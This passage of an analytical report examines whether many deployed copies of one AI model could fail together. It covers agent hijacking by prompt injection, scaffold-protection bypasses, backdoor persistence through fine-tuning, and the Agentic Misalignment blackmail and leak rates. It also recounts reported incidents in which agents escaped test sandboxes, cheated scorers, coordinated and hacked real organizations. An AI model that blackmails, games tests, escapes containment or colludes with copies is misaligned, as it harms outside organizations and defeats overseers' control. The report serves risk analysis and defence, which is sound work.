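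CrowdStrike found much the same bias, often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training a Llama model on R1's answers. The Llama model's parameters came from Meta, so the smaller model probably picked up the bias from R1's answers alone. A flaw can apparently pass between model families this way, without anyone copying the weights.

### Agent hijacking in Chinese models

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's NIST, reported in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents on leading US models to follow instructions planted through prompt injection. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly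 1,000 percent since January.

The announcement was openly political, with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". It compared DeepSeek with American developers, and one of the four American models, gpt-oss, was also open-weight, so the comparison was not strictly between open-weight and API-served models. Publishing the weights does not in itself make an agent easy to hijack. In the second Gray Swan contest, attacks succeeded less often against Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, than against Google's API-served Gemini 2.5 Pro.

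CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also supports this. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2, and none hijacked it. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the US models served over an API. This second test covered only one harmful task and one way of delivering the attack. CAISI tested the US models with their providers' additional safeguards on, so part of their advantage may have come from filters outside the model. An organization that runs its own copy of GLM-5.2 has to supply such filters itself.

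The progress from DeepSeek to GLM-5.2 doesn't help anyone who still runs the older model. If an API provider's next model resists hijacking better, the provider can eventually retire the old one and force its customers to switch. DeepSeek can't retire copies on other people's machines.

### Do flaws survive fine-tuning and compression?

Many open-weight models in use descend from a published model. If fine-tuning removed the parent's flaws, or changed them differently in each descendant, the descendants would be much less correlated than their common origin suggests.

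Some weaknesses survive fine-tuning. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied jailbreaks, prompts that make a model answer requests it should refuse. They developed jailbreaks on several published models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. The jailbreaks worked best on fine-tuned versions of the model they were developed on. An attacker who knows which model a company started from can therefore prepare an attack without seeing the company's version. However, jailbreaks usually produce forbidden text, so this is only indirect evidence about misused credentials.

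*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that a parent model's vulnerability passes to the models derived from it, but a flaw that first appears in a derived model does not pass back to the parent. If researchers found a flaw in Llama, every company using a model derived from Llama would have reason to check its own model. But a company may not know that its model came from Llama if several people have modified and shared it along the way.

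Planted behaviour survives less reliably. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), common types of backdoor lost 50 to 70 percent of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning. If a backdoor originally worked almost every time, and 1,000 descendants each met the trigger once, it would still work in about 300 to 500 of them. The paper also describes a backdoor designed to persist. Some fine-tuning methods that help a model retain its earlier skills also helped it retain the backdoor.

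*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) examines why some backdoors last. Training measures a model's error on a task as a loss, so a strong backdoor has a low loss on the planted behaviour. After one small step of ordinary fine-tuning, that loss is approximately:

old backdoor loss − step size × (ordinary gradient · backdoor gradient)

A gradient is the direction of change in the parameters that increases a loss fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. Ordinary fine-tuning accidentally strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients point in similar directions, making their product positive, and weakens it if they point in opposing directions. Two companies that fine-tune the same compromised model for different tasks could therefore face quite different risks. In the study's experiments, training on example answers weakened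 the backdoors most, but some attacks still worked after a later stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

Compression usually leaves most behaviour intact. Quantization, the most common method, stores each parameter less precisely to save memory. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites an experiment in which quantization changed 5 to 13.6 percent of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, although overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percent. In another experiment, on social bias, up to 21 percent of answers changed, mostly ones the model had been uncertain about. A mistake that the original model makes confidently and repeatedly will therefore probably survive compression.

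Quantization's effect on safety is harder to predict. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), it can make a model refuse less or more often, and moderate 4-bit compression sometimes preserves or even improves trustworthiness. But *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites research in which quantization removed the effects of safety training, and other research in which vulnerabilities appeared only at 4 bits. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) mentions an attack in which a model behaves well at full precision and maliciously after quantization, so someone who tested only the original would miss the problem. Since 72 percent of all versions in the Ollama survey were 4-bit, such a flaw could reach many people who had each compressed the model themselves.

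### Does independent hosting increase diversity?

The best argument for open weights is that separate owners upgrade at different times, fine-tune for different tasks and add different safeguards, so no single mistake or order affects them all. Casper and colleagues count decentralization among the main benefits of open-weight models, along with letting outside researchers study a model and find its flaws.

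Hugging Face benefited from being able to run its own copy of a model in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face asked Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model to analyse logs of the attack, but both refused because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2 to analyse them. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that Hugging Face ran its own copy. If many firms had been attacked at once and had all relied on these Claude models, they might all have met the same refusal.

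The benefit of diversity depends on which models organizations choose. Suppose failures at two firms with the same model have a correlation of 0.1, and failures at two firms with different models are uncorrelated. If everyone uses one model, a large group behaves like about ten independent firms. If the firms divide equally among three models, only a third of the pairs share a model, so the average correlation falls to about 0.033 and the group behaves like about 30 independent firms. The real benefit would be smaller because different models also share mistakes.

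Firms that host their own models may still choose the same ones. The Ollama survey found the same three model families at the top by every measure. A computer with several models also does not necessarily have a backup, because the owner may use each model for a different purpose. More than 40,000 of the computers in the survey had both Llama and Qwen2, but the survey did not show whether either was ever used to check the other's output.

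If 1,000 firms each host their own copy of the same unmodified open-weight model, they avoid a shared provider's outages and bad updates, but every copy still has the same disposition.

### Which kind is more correlated for which cause?

Models served over an API are more correlated than open-weight models in a live compromise, where an intruder changes the model or the software that runs it. The intruder could affect thousands of customers within minutes, while someone who took over an open-weight model's download page could reach only the people who downloaded it afterwards. Open-weight models lose this advantage if many organizations install the latest version automatically, because the download page could then deliver a compromised version to all of them.

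Open-weight and API-served models start out about equally correlated in any disposition left by training, since identical copies have identical dispositions wherever they run. Open-weight copies then tend to diverge as their owners fine-tune them. They may also stay in use longer, and the evidence on inheritance suggests that many keep at least part of the original problem. An API-served model is likely to be more uniform while it is in service, but the provider can end the problem for everyone by retiring it.

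Attackers probably benefit more from reusable attacks when the weights are public. They can study the model's internals and test as many prompts as they need without a provider watching, and no provider can later block a successful prompt for everyone. But the target may be running a modified copy, whereas an attacker with API access to a snapshot can practise on exactly the model that other customers use. Attacks can also transfer between open-weight and API-served models. Given the transfer results from the second Gray Swan contest, a prompt that beat Claude might also beat older open-weight models.

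Late patching is a much bigger problem with open-weight models than with models served over an API. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes organizations that reuse other people's fine-tuned models and must each decide whether to deploy, block or patch them, often without knowing how the supplier trained them. Suppose 1,000 organizations use a model with a known flaw. If a provider corrects it for everyone in two days, the total exposure is 2,000 organization-days. If the organizations run their own copies, and a tenth of those still using the flawed model replace it each month, about 280 will still have the flaw after a year. The total exposure would eventually reach about 300,000 organization-days, or 150 times as much.

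## How far do differences between deployments limit a shared fault?

Differences between deployments can limit a shared fault a lot. The fault causes harm at an organization only if the organization's agent runs the affected version, encounters the trigger, and has a scaffold that allows the harmful action. In one set of experiments, attacks on the same model succeeded from 0 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the scaffold and its settings. But many organizations use the same few scaffolds and keep the default settings, so their deployments may differ less than they seem to.

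### What can differ

Suppose a model tends to create a spare administrator account when it learns that another model will soon replace it. Every copy shares this tendency, but many ordinary differences between deployments could prevent it from causing harm at a particular organization.

| What differs | How it could prevent or limit the harm |
|---|---|
| Model version | An older snapshot doesn't have the disposition |
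| System prompt | The prompt forbids the agent to create accounts |
| Data | The agent never reads the email about its replacement |
| Tools | The agent has no tool for managing accounts |
| Scope | The credential can create ordinary accounts but not administrators |
| Approval rules | A person must approve each new account |
| Network limits | The agent can't send the new password outside the organization |
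| Logging | Staff see the account the next morning and delete it |

Most of these differences exist for reasons unrelated to the disposition. The bank's agent, for example, can't create accounts because restarting servers doesn't require it. Organizations therefore get some protection without having to foresee the fault, which is the best argument against a simultaneous foothold. Any one of these obstacles, if it holds, is enough to stop the fault at that organization.

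### The same model in different situations

The best-known evidence that a model's disposition depends on the situation is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study of 16 models from several developers. Each model played an email agent at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. In the main scenario, the agent was instructed to promote American interests. It then read emails showing that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that an executive planned to replace the agent that day, and that the executive was having an affair. The researchers counted how often the agent blackmailed the executive. In another scenario, the agent could leak a military contractor's blueprints to a competitor.

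The results for Claude Opus 4, from 100 runs of each version, varied greatly:

| Situation | Harmful action | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting goal and threat of replacement | Blackmail | 96% |
| The same, with an instruction not to do it | Blackmail | 37% |
| Threat of replacement only | Blackmail | 86% |
| Neither | Blackmail | 0% |
| Conflicting goal and threat of replacement | Leaking blueprints | 96% |
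| The same, with an instruction not to do it | Leaking blueprints | 75% |
| Conflicting goal only, eight different goals | Leaking blueprints | 2–84% |

The rate in the last row was lowest when the prompt told the agent to put ethical principles first and highest when it told the agent to protect individual autonomy. Two organizations that gave the same snapshot different goals could therefore face very different risks. When the models faced neither a threat nor a conflicting goal, none of the 16 blackmailed anyone, and only one leaked anything, once in 100 runs.

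An ordinary hospital or bank is probably much closer to that last condition than to the main scenario. Anthropic repeatedly revised the prompts to make its own models misbehave, and closed off gentler options by making other executives unreachable. One part of the trigger could still be common, because many agents might read about their replacement when a provider retires a snapshot. But most of those agents would not find a secret to exploit while also lacking a harmless way to object.

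In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Zvi quotes one of the researchers, who attributed the absence of such behaviour in real use to limited permissions, human approval and sandboxes. That is plausible, but it would be hard to tell whether the behaviour is absent because of these protections or because the trigger is rare. The same researcher was surprised that prompts tuned on a Claude model worked unchanged on models from other companies. However, their effect varied widely. In the main scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro resorted to blackmail in 95 percent of runs and GPT-4o in 15 percent.

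These models are now old, and Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. Their own experiments show that small differences in a prompt still matter. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 conversations in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether that model had complied. The right answer was always "no". When the prompt warned that developers would use a "no" to train future models out of such refusals, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer 74.4 percent of the time. When one sentence was changed to say that developers would instead use a "yes" to train future models out of complying, the figure fell to 3.3 percent.

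The researchers picked conversations on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so 74.4 percent is not a typical error rate. But the experiment is good evidence that one sentence can determine whether a disposition has much effect. Organizations that copied the same sentence from a template would share the high rate and lose the protection that differences between deployments can provide.

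The task an employee gives the agent also matters. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) studied attacks hidden in the files of a software project. The attacks succeeded most often, and the agent was least likely to warn the user, when the user asked it to run the project's tests. This pattern held for all four combinations of model and coding agent. But running tests is a routine request, so this trigger would not be rare among software firms.

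A planted instruction may do nothing if its trigger never comes. In *HarnessSafe*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid malicious content in places where an agent keeps information between tasks, such as its memory, and later made an ordinary request that could activate it. With Claude Haiku 4.5 running in Claude Code, the attacks succeeded in 25.8 percent of 279 cases. None succeeded when the researchers left out the later request.

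### One model in several scaffolds

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in six coding scaffolds, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. They hid attacks in the material for 23 tasks. For example, maintenance notes described emptying a job queue as a necessary repair step. The researchers then checked whether the harm had happened, such as whether a file had changed or a secret had reached the attacker. They tested each protection on its own small set of tasks, so the rows below compare each protection on and off but don't rank the protections against one another.

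| Protection | Average attack success without it | Average with it | Range across scaffolds with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model reviews requests for permission | 95.6% | 29.2% | 0–82% |
| Limits on network access | 57.1% | 0.8% | 0–5% |
| A list of permitted commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 18–95% |
| Limits on which files the agent may change | 95.0% | 46.9% | 0–98% |

The last column is the most relevant to how far a shared fault reaches. Limits on file changes stopped every attack in Codex CLI but made no difference in Claude Code. Two firms could therefore run the same model, turn on what looks like the same protection, and get opposite results. A list of permitted commands can also be bypassed. In one run, Qwen Code blocked a malicious program, but the agent then ran it through Python, which was on the list.

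A scaffold can have a low attack success rate without being good at recognizing attacks. With the reviewer on, no attack succeeded in Qwen Code, but the agent also passed only half of the checks on its legitimate work. Gemini CLI passed 95 percent of those checks, and 3 percent of attacks succeeded. The reviewer was an AI model with fixed criteria, so a tired or hurried person might approve more.

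Other experiments found smaller but still large differences:

- Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Sol in three scaffolds. Attacks succeeded in 4.0 percent of cases in Codex CLI, 5.2 percent in OpenClaw, which could not run every case, and 16.9 percent in Claude Code.
- In *Your AI, My Shell* (2025), attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 41.1 percent of the time in GitHub Copilot and 76.8 percent in Cursor. For Claude 4 the figures were 52.2 and 69.1 percent.
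- *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) compared agents that write a plan before acting with agents that decide each step as they go. Planning lowered attack success for three of the four models, including a 20 percent reduction for Gemini 3 Flash.

Scaffolds also affect how competent an agent is, so the same model may be able to carry out a difficult harmful action in one deployment but not in another. In *EverydayBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna completed between 13 and 32 percent of ordinary office and research tasks, depending on which of four scaffolds it ran in.

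A scaffold can make a model less safe. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, gave four GPT models 50 harmful chemistry requests, with and without five scaffolds built for scientists. GPT-5.2 on its own gave a harmful answer to 2 percent of plainly worded requests. The scaffold STELLA left this rate unchanged, while DrugAgent raised it to 72 percent. Across all the models and styles of attack, the effect of adding a scaffold ranged from a 20-point fall in the rate to a 70-point rise. A provider's safety tests on the bare model may therefore be a poor guide to the safety of some of its customers' agents.

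The best evidence that scaffolds matter less than this is *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a study with 60,112 evaluations of six models. Two of the three scaffolds changed average safety scores by less than a point. The third, which splits a question into parts for separate copies of the model, lowered them by 7.3 points. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in results, while the choice of safety test explained 15.1 percent. But the same scaffold sometimes had opposite effects on different models, which the averages don't show. In tests of whether models flatter users, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

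Gringras measured answers to test questions, so there were no actions for a scaffold to block. The reductions Zhu and colleagues found came mostly from blocking actions. The studies suggest that scaffolds protect organizations more reliably by restricting what an agent can do than by changing what it tries to do. An organization that customizes its prompts but doesn't restrict the agent's actions may have much less protection than its unusual setup suggests.

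### An estimate of reach

These differences can be turned into a rough estimate:

reach = N × share with privileged access × share on the affected version × share meeting the trigger × share whose scaffold permits the action × share where local controls fail

N is the number of organizations that run agents on the model family. Local controls are protections outside the scaffold, such as a rule in the hospital's account system that blocks new administrators until a manager confirms them. The numbers below are illustrative.

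| Step | Share that passes | Organizations left |
|---|---|---|
| Run agents on the model family | – | 10,000 |
| Have given the agent privileged access | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| Use the affected version | 0.6 | 1,200 |
| Meet the trigger | 0.5 | 600 |
| Have a scaffold that permits the action | 0.5 | 300 |
| Have local controls that fail | 0.5 | 150 |

None of these shares is especially small, but together they remove 98.5 percent of the organizations, leaving 150. That is far fewer than the 1,000 harmed in the earlier shared-fault example, which assumed that a tenth of firms would suffer, but more than the roughly 100 organizations that intruders hacked through SolarWinds.

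Each share must describe only the organizations that passed the earlier steps, because the shares are probably related. A company that gives its agent wide access often does so to avoid supervising it, and may choose a permissive scaffold for the same reason. Suppose half of all organizations have scaffolds that would permit the action, but 80 percent of those that reach this step do. Then 480 organizations pass it, and reach is 240. Multiplying the averages for all organizations would give only 300 and 150.

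The experiments give some idea of how uncertain the scaffold step is. If we used the average success rates from Zhu and colleagues' approval test as the share at that step, reach would be about 90 when a second model reviewed each request and about 290 when the scaffold approved everything. The substitution is rough because their rates also depend on whether the model attempted the action.

The calculation assumes that every agent that encounters the trigger attempts the action. If only one in ten did, reach would be 15 after one encounter per agent, though a busy agent might encounter the trigger repeatedly.

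The estimate is also an average, which can be misleading when organizations share scaffolds. Suppose all 600 organizations that meet the trigger use the same scaffold, and there is an even chance that it permits the action. The expected reach is still 150, but the actual reach will be either 0 or 300. Separate deployments make a disaster less likely only to the extent that they really differ, and many organizations get their scaffolds from the same suppliers.

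### The LiteLLM compromise, March 2026

LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes requests from a company's software to models from many providers. It lets a company switch from OpenAI to Anthropic without rewriting its applications, so it often holds credentials for both. According to SQLServerCentral's *This Week's AI Trust Problem Became Everyone's Problem*, people download it about 3.4 million times a day, and an estimated 36 percent of cloud environments contain it.

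On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the added code searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, then sent them to an address the attackers controlled. SQLServerCentral reports that it also installed a persistent backdoor and could spread through a company's server cluster. The backdoor would have given the attackers continuing access whichever model the company used.

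The attackers apparently got in through another supplier. According to SQLServerCentral, they first compromised Trivy, a vulnerability scanner. LiteLLM's release system used Trivy without specifying a version, so it ran the compromised scanner, which exposed LiteLLM's publishing credentials. LiteLLM also believes the attack began with Trivy.

Sources disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM put it at about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) reports that the upload began at 10:39 UTC and that PyPI quarantined the packages at 13:38, almost three hours later. LiteLLM's 3.4 million downloads a day amount to about 94,000 in 40 minutes and about 420,000 in three hours. Both figures overstate the number of victims, because many of these downloads would have been repeats or older versions.

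The company FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI. Its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how hundreds of bots spammed the public discussion before someone using the owner's account closed it. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) states that the malicious packages were gone by 16:00 UTC and that a check of the last 20 versions found no sign of further tampering.

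Differences between deployments still protected many users. Companies that had pinned LiteLLM to a specific version did not receive the malicious code, and neither did those using its official packaged server or its cloud service. Other companies were exposed without having chosen LiteLLM, because an agent framework or another tool had installed it.

The incident is strong evidence that organizations using different models can share a weak point. A bank that used two providers to avoid depending on either could have lost its credentials for both through one gateway. The incident is not evidence of a shared disposition, because the malware worked without any model's cooperation.

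### Default settings and common connectors

Organizations can share a weakness just by keeping a scaffold's default settings. Zhu and colleagues examined 40 coding scaffolds for ten security-related features. They confirmed the feature in 205 of the 400 scaffold-feature pairs, but in 109 of those it was off until the user turned it on. Of 31 scaffolds with a confirmed read-only mode, 30 left it off by default. Only four of the 40 scaffolds had a confirmed filter for injected instructions.

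Of the 30 scaffolds that could approve an agent's actions automatically, 26 left this off by default. But users have a reason to turn it on, because in the experiments it raised the share of legitimate work that agents completed from 77 to 95 percent. With Claude Code, however, automatic approval slightly reduced the work completed and raised attack success from 43 to 100 percent.

An organization may not be able to tell which protections it has. The researchers could not determine whether a feature existed or was turned on in 53 percent of the combinations for closed-source scaffolds, compared with 16 percent for open-source ones.

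Concentration is harder to measure for scaffolds than for models, since many scaffolds are free and leave no payment record. The two are probably related, because developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI supply scaffolds for their own models. A company that chooses Claude may well use Claude Code too, and would then share both the model's dispositions and the scaffold's defaults with thousands of others. The faulty changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026 reached users of three products in this way.

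A widely used scaffold can also spread protection. In *SafeHarness* (2026), adding the same safeguards to three scaffold designs cut unsafe behaviour in each by 19 to 24 percentage points. If the maker of such a scaffold turned these kinds of safeguards on by default, organizations that never change their settings would benefit most.

Deployments can also share connectors. Many scaffolds use the Model Context Protocol to reach outside tools, and each tool comes with a written description that the model reads to learn how to use it. Zhu and colleagues hid an instruction in one of these descriptions that told the agent to make a forbidden request. Across their tests of such connections, restricting which tools the agent could use lowered attack success from 82 to 54 percent. If the hospital and the bank connected their agents to the same tool server, both agents could read the same malicious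 description, even if they used different models and scaffolds. The consequences would depend on each agent's access rights.

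## Would many copies act at the same time or toward the same end?

Copies of one model could well misbehave in the same week if they all encountered the same condition. There is much less reason to expect copies at separate organizations to work toward a shared goal. Hundreds of OpenAI agents worked together to attack Hugging Face in July 2026, but they were all taking tests at one company and could read one another's messages. Agents at a hospital and a bank normally can't read each other's messages.

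### Three meanings of "simultaneous"

The argument's last step is that access granted separately by many organizations can become something like a simultaneous foothold. "Simultaneous" could mean that the copies have access at the same time, that they misbehave at the same time, or that they plan to act together.

| Meaning | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Many copies hold access at once | On an ordinary Tuesday, agents at 500 firms all have working credentials | Only that the firms granted them |
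| Many copies misbehave in the same period | A provider announces that it will retire the model, and agents at 500 firms create spare administrator accounts that week | A shared disposition or flaw, a condition that reaches many agents at about the same time, and scaffolds that permit the action |
| Many copies pursue a joint aim | A software firm's agent hides a program in a release, and its customers' agents install the release and ignore the warnings | An aim that the copies share, and some way to make their actions fit together |

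Customer counts and payment records are evidence about access, but they don't show how any agent will behave. Many agents could also misbehave at the same time without sharing an aim. If agents at 500 firms created spare accounts in one week, each could have reacted separately to the same announcement, and the accounts might sit unused. Copies could also work toward the same end months apart.

Copies with the same disposition can also work against one another. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes an Australian man who asked an AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and used it to remove a stranger from the list. If 50 members had assistants with the same disposition, all 50 assistants might misbehave on the same evening, but each would be trying to remove the other assistants'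 members from the list.

### Christiano's correlated automation failure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) makes the best-known argument that AI systems could fail together. It argues that training keeps whatever ways of choosing actions score well. A system that sought influence for its own sake would score well too, because good work is a way to gain influence. Testing might not weed it out, since it would have a strong reason to behave well in tests.

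While people can still correct mistakes, such systems gain most by being useful. But society may come to depend on them so heavily that it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". The systems' incentives would then change, and they would become "more interested in controlling influence after the resulting catastrophe" than in continuing to cooperate. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could make a few automated systems fail. Those failures would enlarge the disturbance, making conditions less like those in other systems' training and causing more of them to fail.

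The most uncertain part is how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Christiano thought it very plausible that developers would encounter some by default, but did not know how common they would be. Christiano also saw a reason for hope, because training changes a model gradually and the model might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending. The claim about testing is easier to accept, because models can already adjust their behaviour to their audience. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions during a test might have caused real harm, the model was more willing to admit that they might have after reading that no outside observer would see its answers.

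The change in incentives could explain how copies might act together without communicating, because each would conclude separately that people could no longer recover. But an ordinary agent would find this hard to judge. The bank's agent sees little besides server logs, and would have to tell from them whether the whole economy had passed the point where people could recover. If it acted too early, the bank could switch it off.

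The cascade at the end needs much less. Systems could fail in unfamiliar conditions whether or not any of them were seeking influence, and copies of one model would be especially likely to fail in similar ways. This combines common-mode failure with propagation, as defined earlier. But it involves no joint aim, and the systems that remained afterwards could each seek influence for itself. In a reply, Wei Dai suggested that AI systems might merge their goals and so avoid the difficulties people face in coordinating. Christiano thought this would make the danger worse but did not consider it part of the basic story.

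### Carlsmith on correlation without coordination

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reached a related conclusion in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which considers the risk that some capable AI agents that make plans and understand their own strategic position might seek power in ways nobody intended. He argued that the misbehaviour of many such systems "can add up to catastrophe" even if they never coordinate and no single one is the cause. This is plausible for harms that accumulate, such as thousands of small thefts, but less plausible for harms that depend on a combination of actions, such as the tampered release.

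Carlsmith also noted that "safety-relevant properties of AI systems can be correlated" without any coordination between the people who build them. If making AI safe is hard for one developer, it is probably hard for the rest. Failures of alignment techniques can be correlated too. Dung and Mai argue that combining several techniques protects people only to the extent that the techniques fail under different conditions. These correlations affect whether systems are safe, but unsafe agents might still misbehave at different times and want different things.

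Carlsmith wrote that copies of a misaligned system might coordinate much better than groups of people do. This would help them once they were in contact, but it doesn't explain how an agent at the hospital would find its counterpart at the bank. Carlsmith also expected misaligned systems to compete with one another and with people, and warned against assuming that a system that seeks power will get it.

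Carlsmith compares this to hiring a contractor. A company pays a contractor for work but doesn't hand over its bank account, so the two can have different interests without much danger. Giving an AI agent an administrator's credential removes some of this protection, but each agent's credential covers only one organization, so no single agent gains much power over the rest of the economy.

### Reasons to expect copies to stay separate

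Copies work in different situations, so many would never encounter a given trigger. Their goals also differ, because an agent usually gets its goal from its instructions. The hospital's agent, for example, is trying to finish this morning's accounts. An agent may also keep nothing from one session to the next unless its scaffold stores it. If most failures are erratic, copies that go wrong will rarely do so in the same direction.

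Forgetting is only a partial protection, though. It makes long plans difficult, but every new session still starts with any disposition that is in the model's parameters.

Copies at separate organizations also can't usually observe one another, but each might try to predict the others by assuming that identical copies would respond to a public event much as it does. Suppose a plan works only if at least half of 1,000 copies act on the same day, and each copy has a 40 percent chance of acting when it reads about the event. About 400 would act, the plan would fail, and people would discover those copies. If the chance were 60 percent, the plan would almost certainly work. So copies could act together without communicating, but only if they read about the same event, interpreted it the same way and had a strong enough tendency to act. Their different prompts and tasks make each of these conditions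 less likely.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on an internal research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but separate runs exchanged information through shared systems. The agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, mostly hoping to cheat on the test. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

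METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents helped one another cheat between July 7 and 13, and 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common stated reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Others sought answers to their own tasks, or access and credentials that the group could use. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 percent of the activity, and the research model for most of the rest.

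The agents were commonly triggered by tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These were 198 of the test's 898 tasks but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that had been solved. The agents also shared a mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they had found their answers. Most already had the right answer by cheating, and the scorer checked only the answer, so their further work could not have improved their scores.

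The agents developed a joint aim to some extent. They divided up the work, and some stopped pursuing their own tasks and looked for things that would be useful to the group. One hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorized, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead. But others refused to take part, so sharing parameters was evidently not enough to make every copy join. Some also got in one another's way. OpenAI concluded that the group was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

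This joint aim seems to have come from the test and the messages more than from a lasting goal in the parameters. If the agents had been unable to communicate, they might have made hundreds of separate attempts to cheat. The tendency to look for other agents is more worrying, because it may be in the parameters. OpenAI believes that this tendency developed from training in which agents were allowed to work together. It also found that unauthorized communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI never intended to release that model, but a customer's model could acquire the same tendency from similar training.

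Agents can also find one another outside a developer's own systems. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left about 18,000 posts on a public wiki during a web research task. OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved. Agents at different organizations could in principle read the same public page, so they are less isolated from one another than they appear. But the agents on the wiki, too, had similar tasks and a reason to share answers.

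The investigation by METR and Redwood Research was narrow. OpenAI chose the period and supplied about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from those seven days. Agents had begun using unapproved channels in May, so the investigators could not study how the practice developed.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations. The prompts told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

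In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. The incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to give up. Muncaster reported that a fault in the test software prevented the model from stopping, and that it went on to break into an outside organization's machine. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

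In each of the seven runs, one copy worked alone. Anthropic found no coordination and no goal beyond the assigned task, so these incidents are not evidence that copies would pursue a shared goal.

Four of the runs are good evidence that copies can misbehave in the same way without any contact. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. In four separate runs, Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and carried on despite recognizing that it was real. A shared disposition and a shared trigger were enough to produce the same behavior. Four runs are too few to show how often other copies would have done the same.

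Anthropic recreated another of the incidents, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent. At those rates, if 1,000 copies of one model met this situation on the same day, about 800 would cause severe harm if the model were Mythos 5, and about 300 if it were one of the newer models. The real number could be lower for the newer models, because they caused harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

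Reruns also made the most encouraging incident less reassuring. An internal research model had stopped its attack once it identified its target as real, and in July Anthropic gave this as a reason for cautious optimism. But when researchers restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the original outcome was apparently luck. One agent's good behaviour at one organization is therefore a poor guide to what its copies would do elsewhere, even in the same situation.

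Anthropic also changed its interpretation. In July it considered the incidents closer to operational mistakes than to alignment failures, since the models had false information about where they were. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* had already described the Hugging Face attack as a demonstration of misalignment. That seems right, but the agents were misaligned in that they used harmful means to finish a task people had given them, whereas Christiano's argument concerns systems that seek influence for its own sake.

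At both companies, agents misbehaved after they could not complete their tasks by legitimate means. An outage at a large cloud service could put thousands of customers' agents in that position at once, and some might look for a workaround using whatever credentials they had. This is a guess, but researchers could test it.

### From tests to customers' agents

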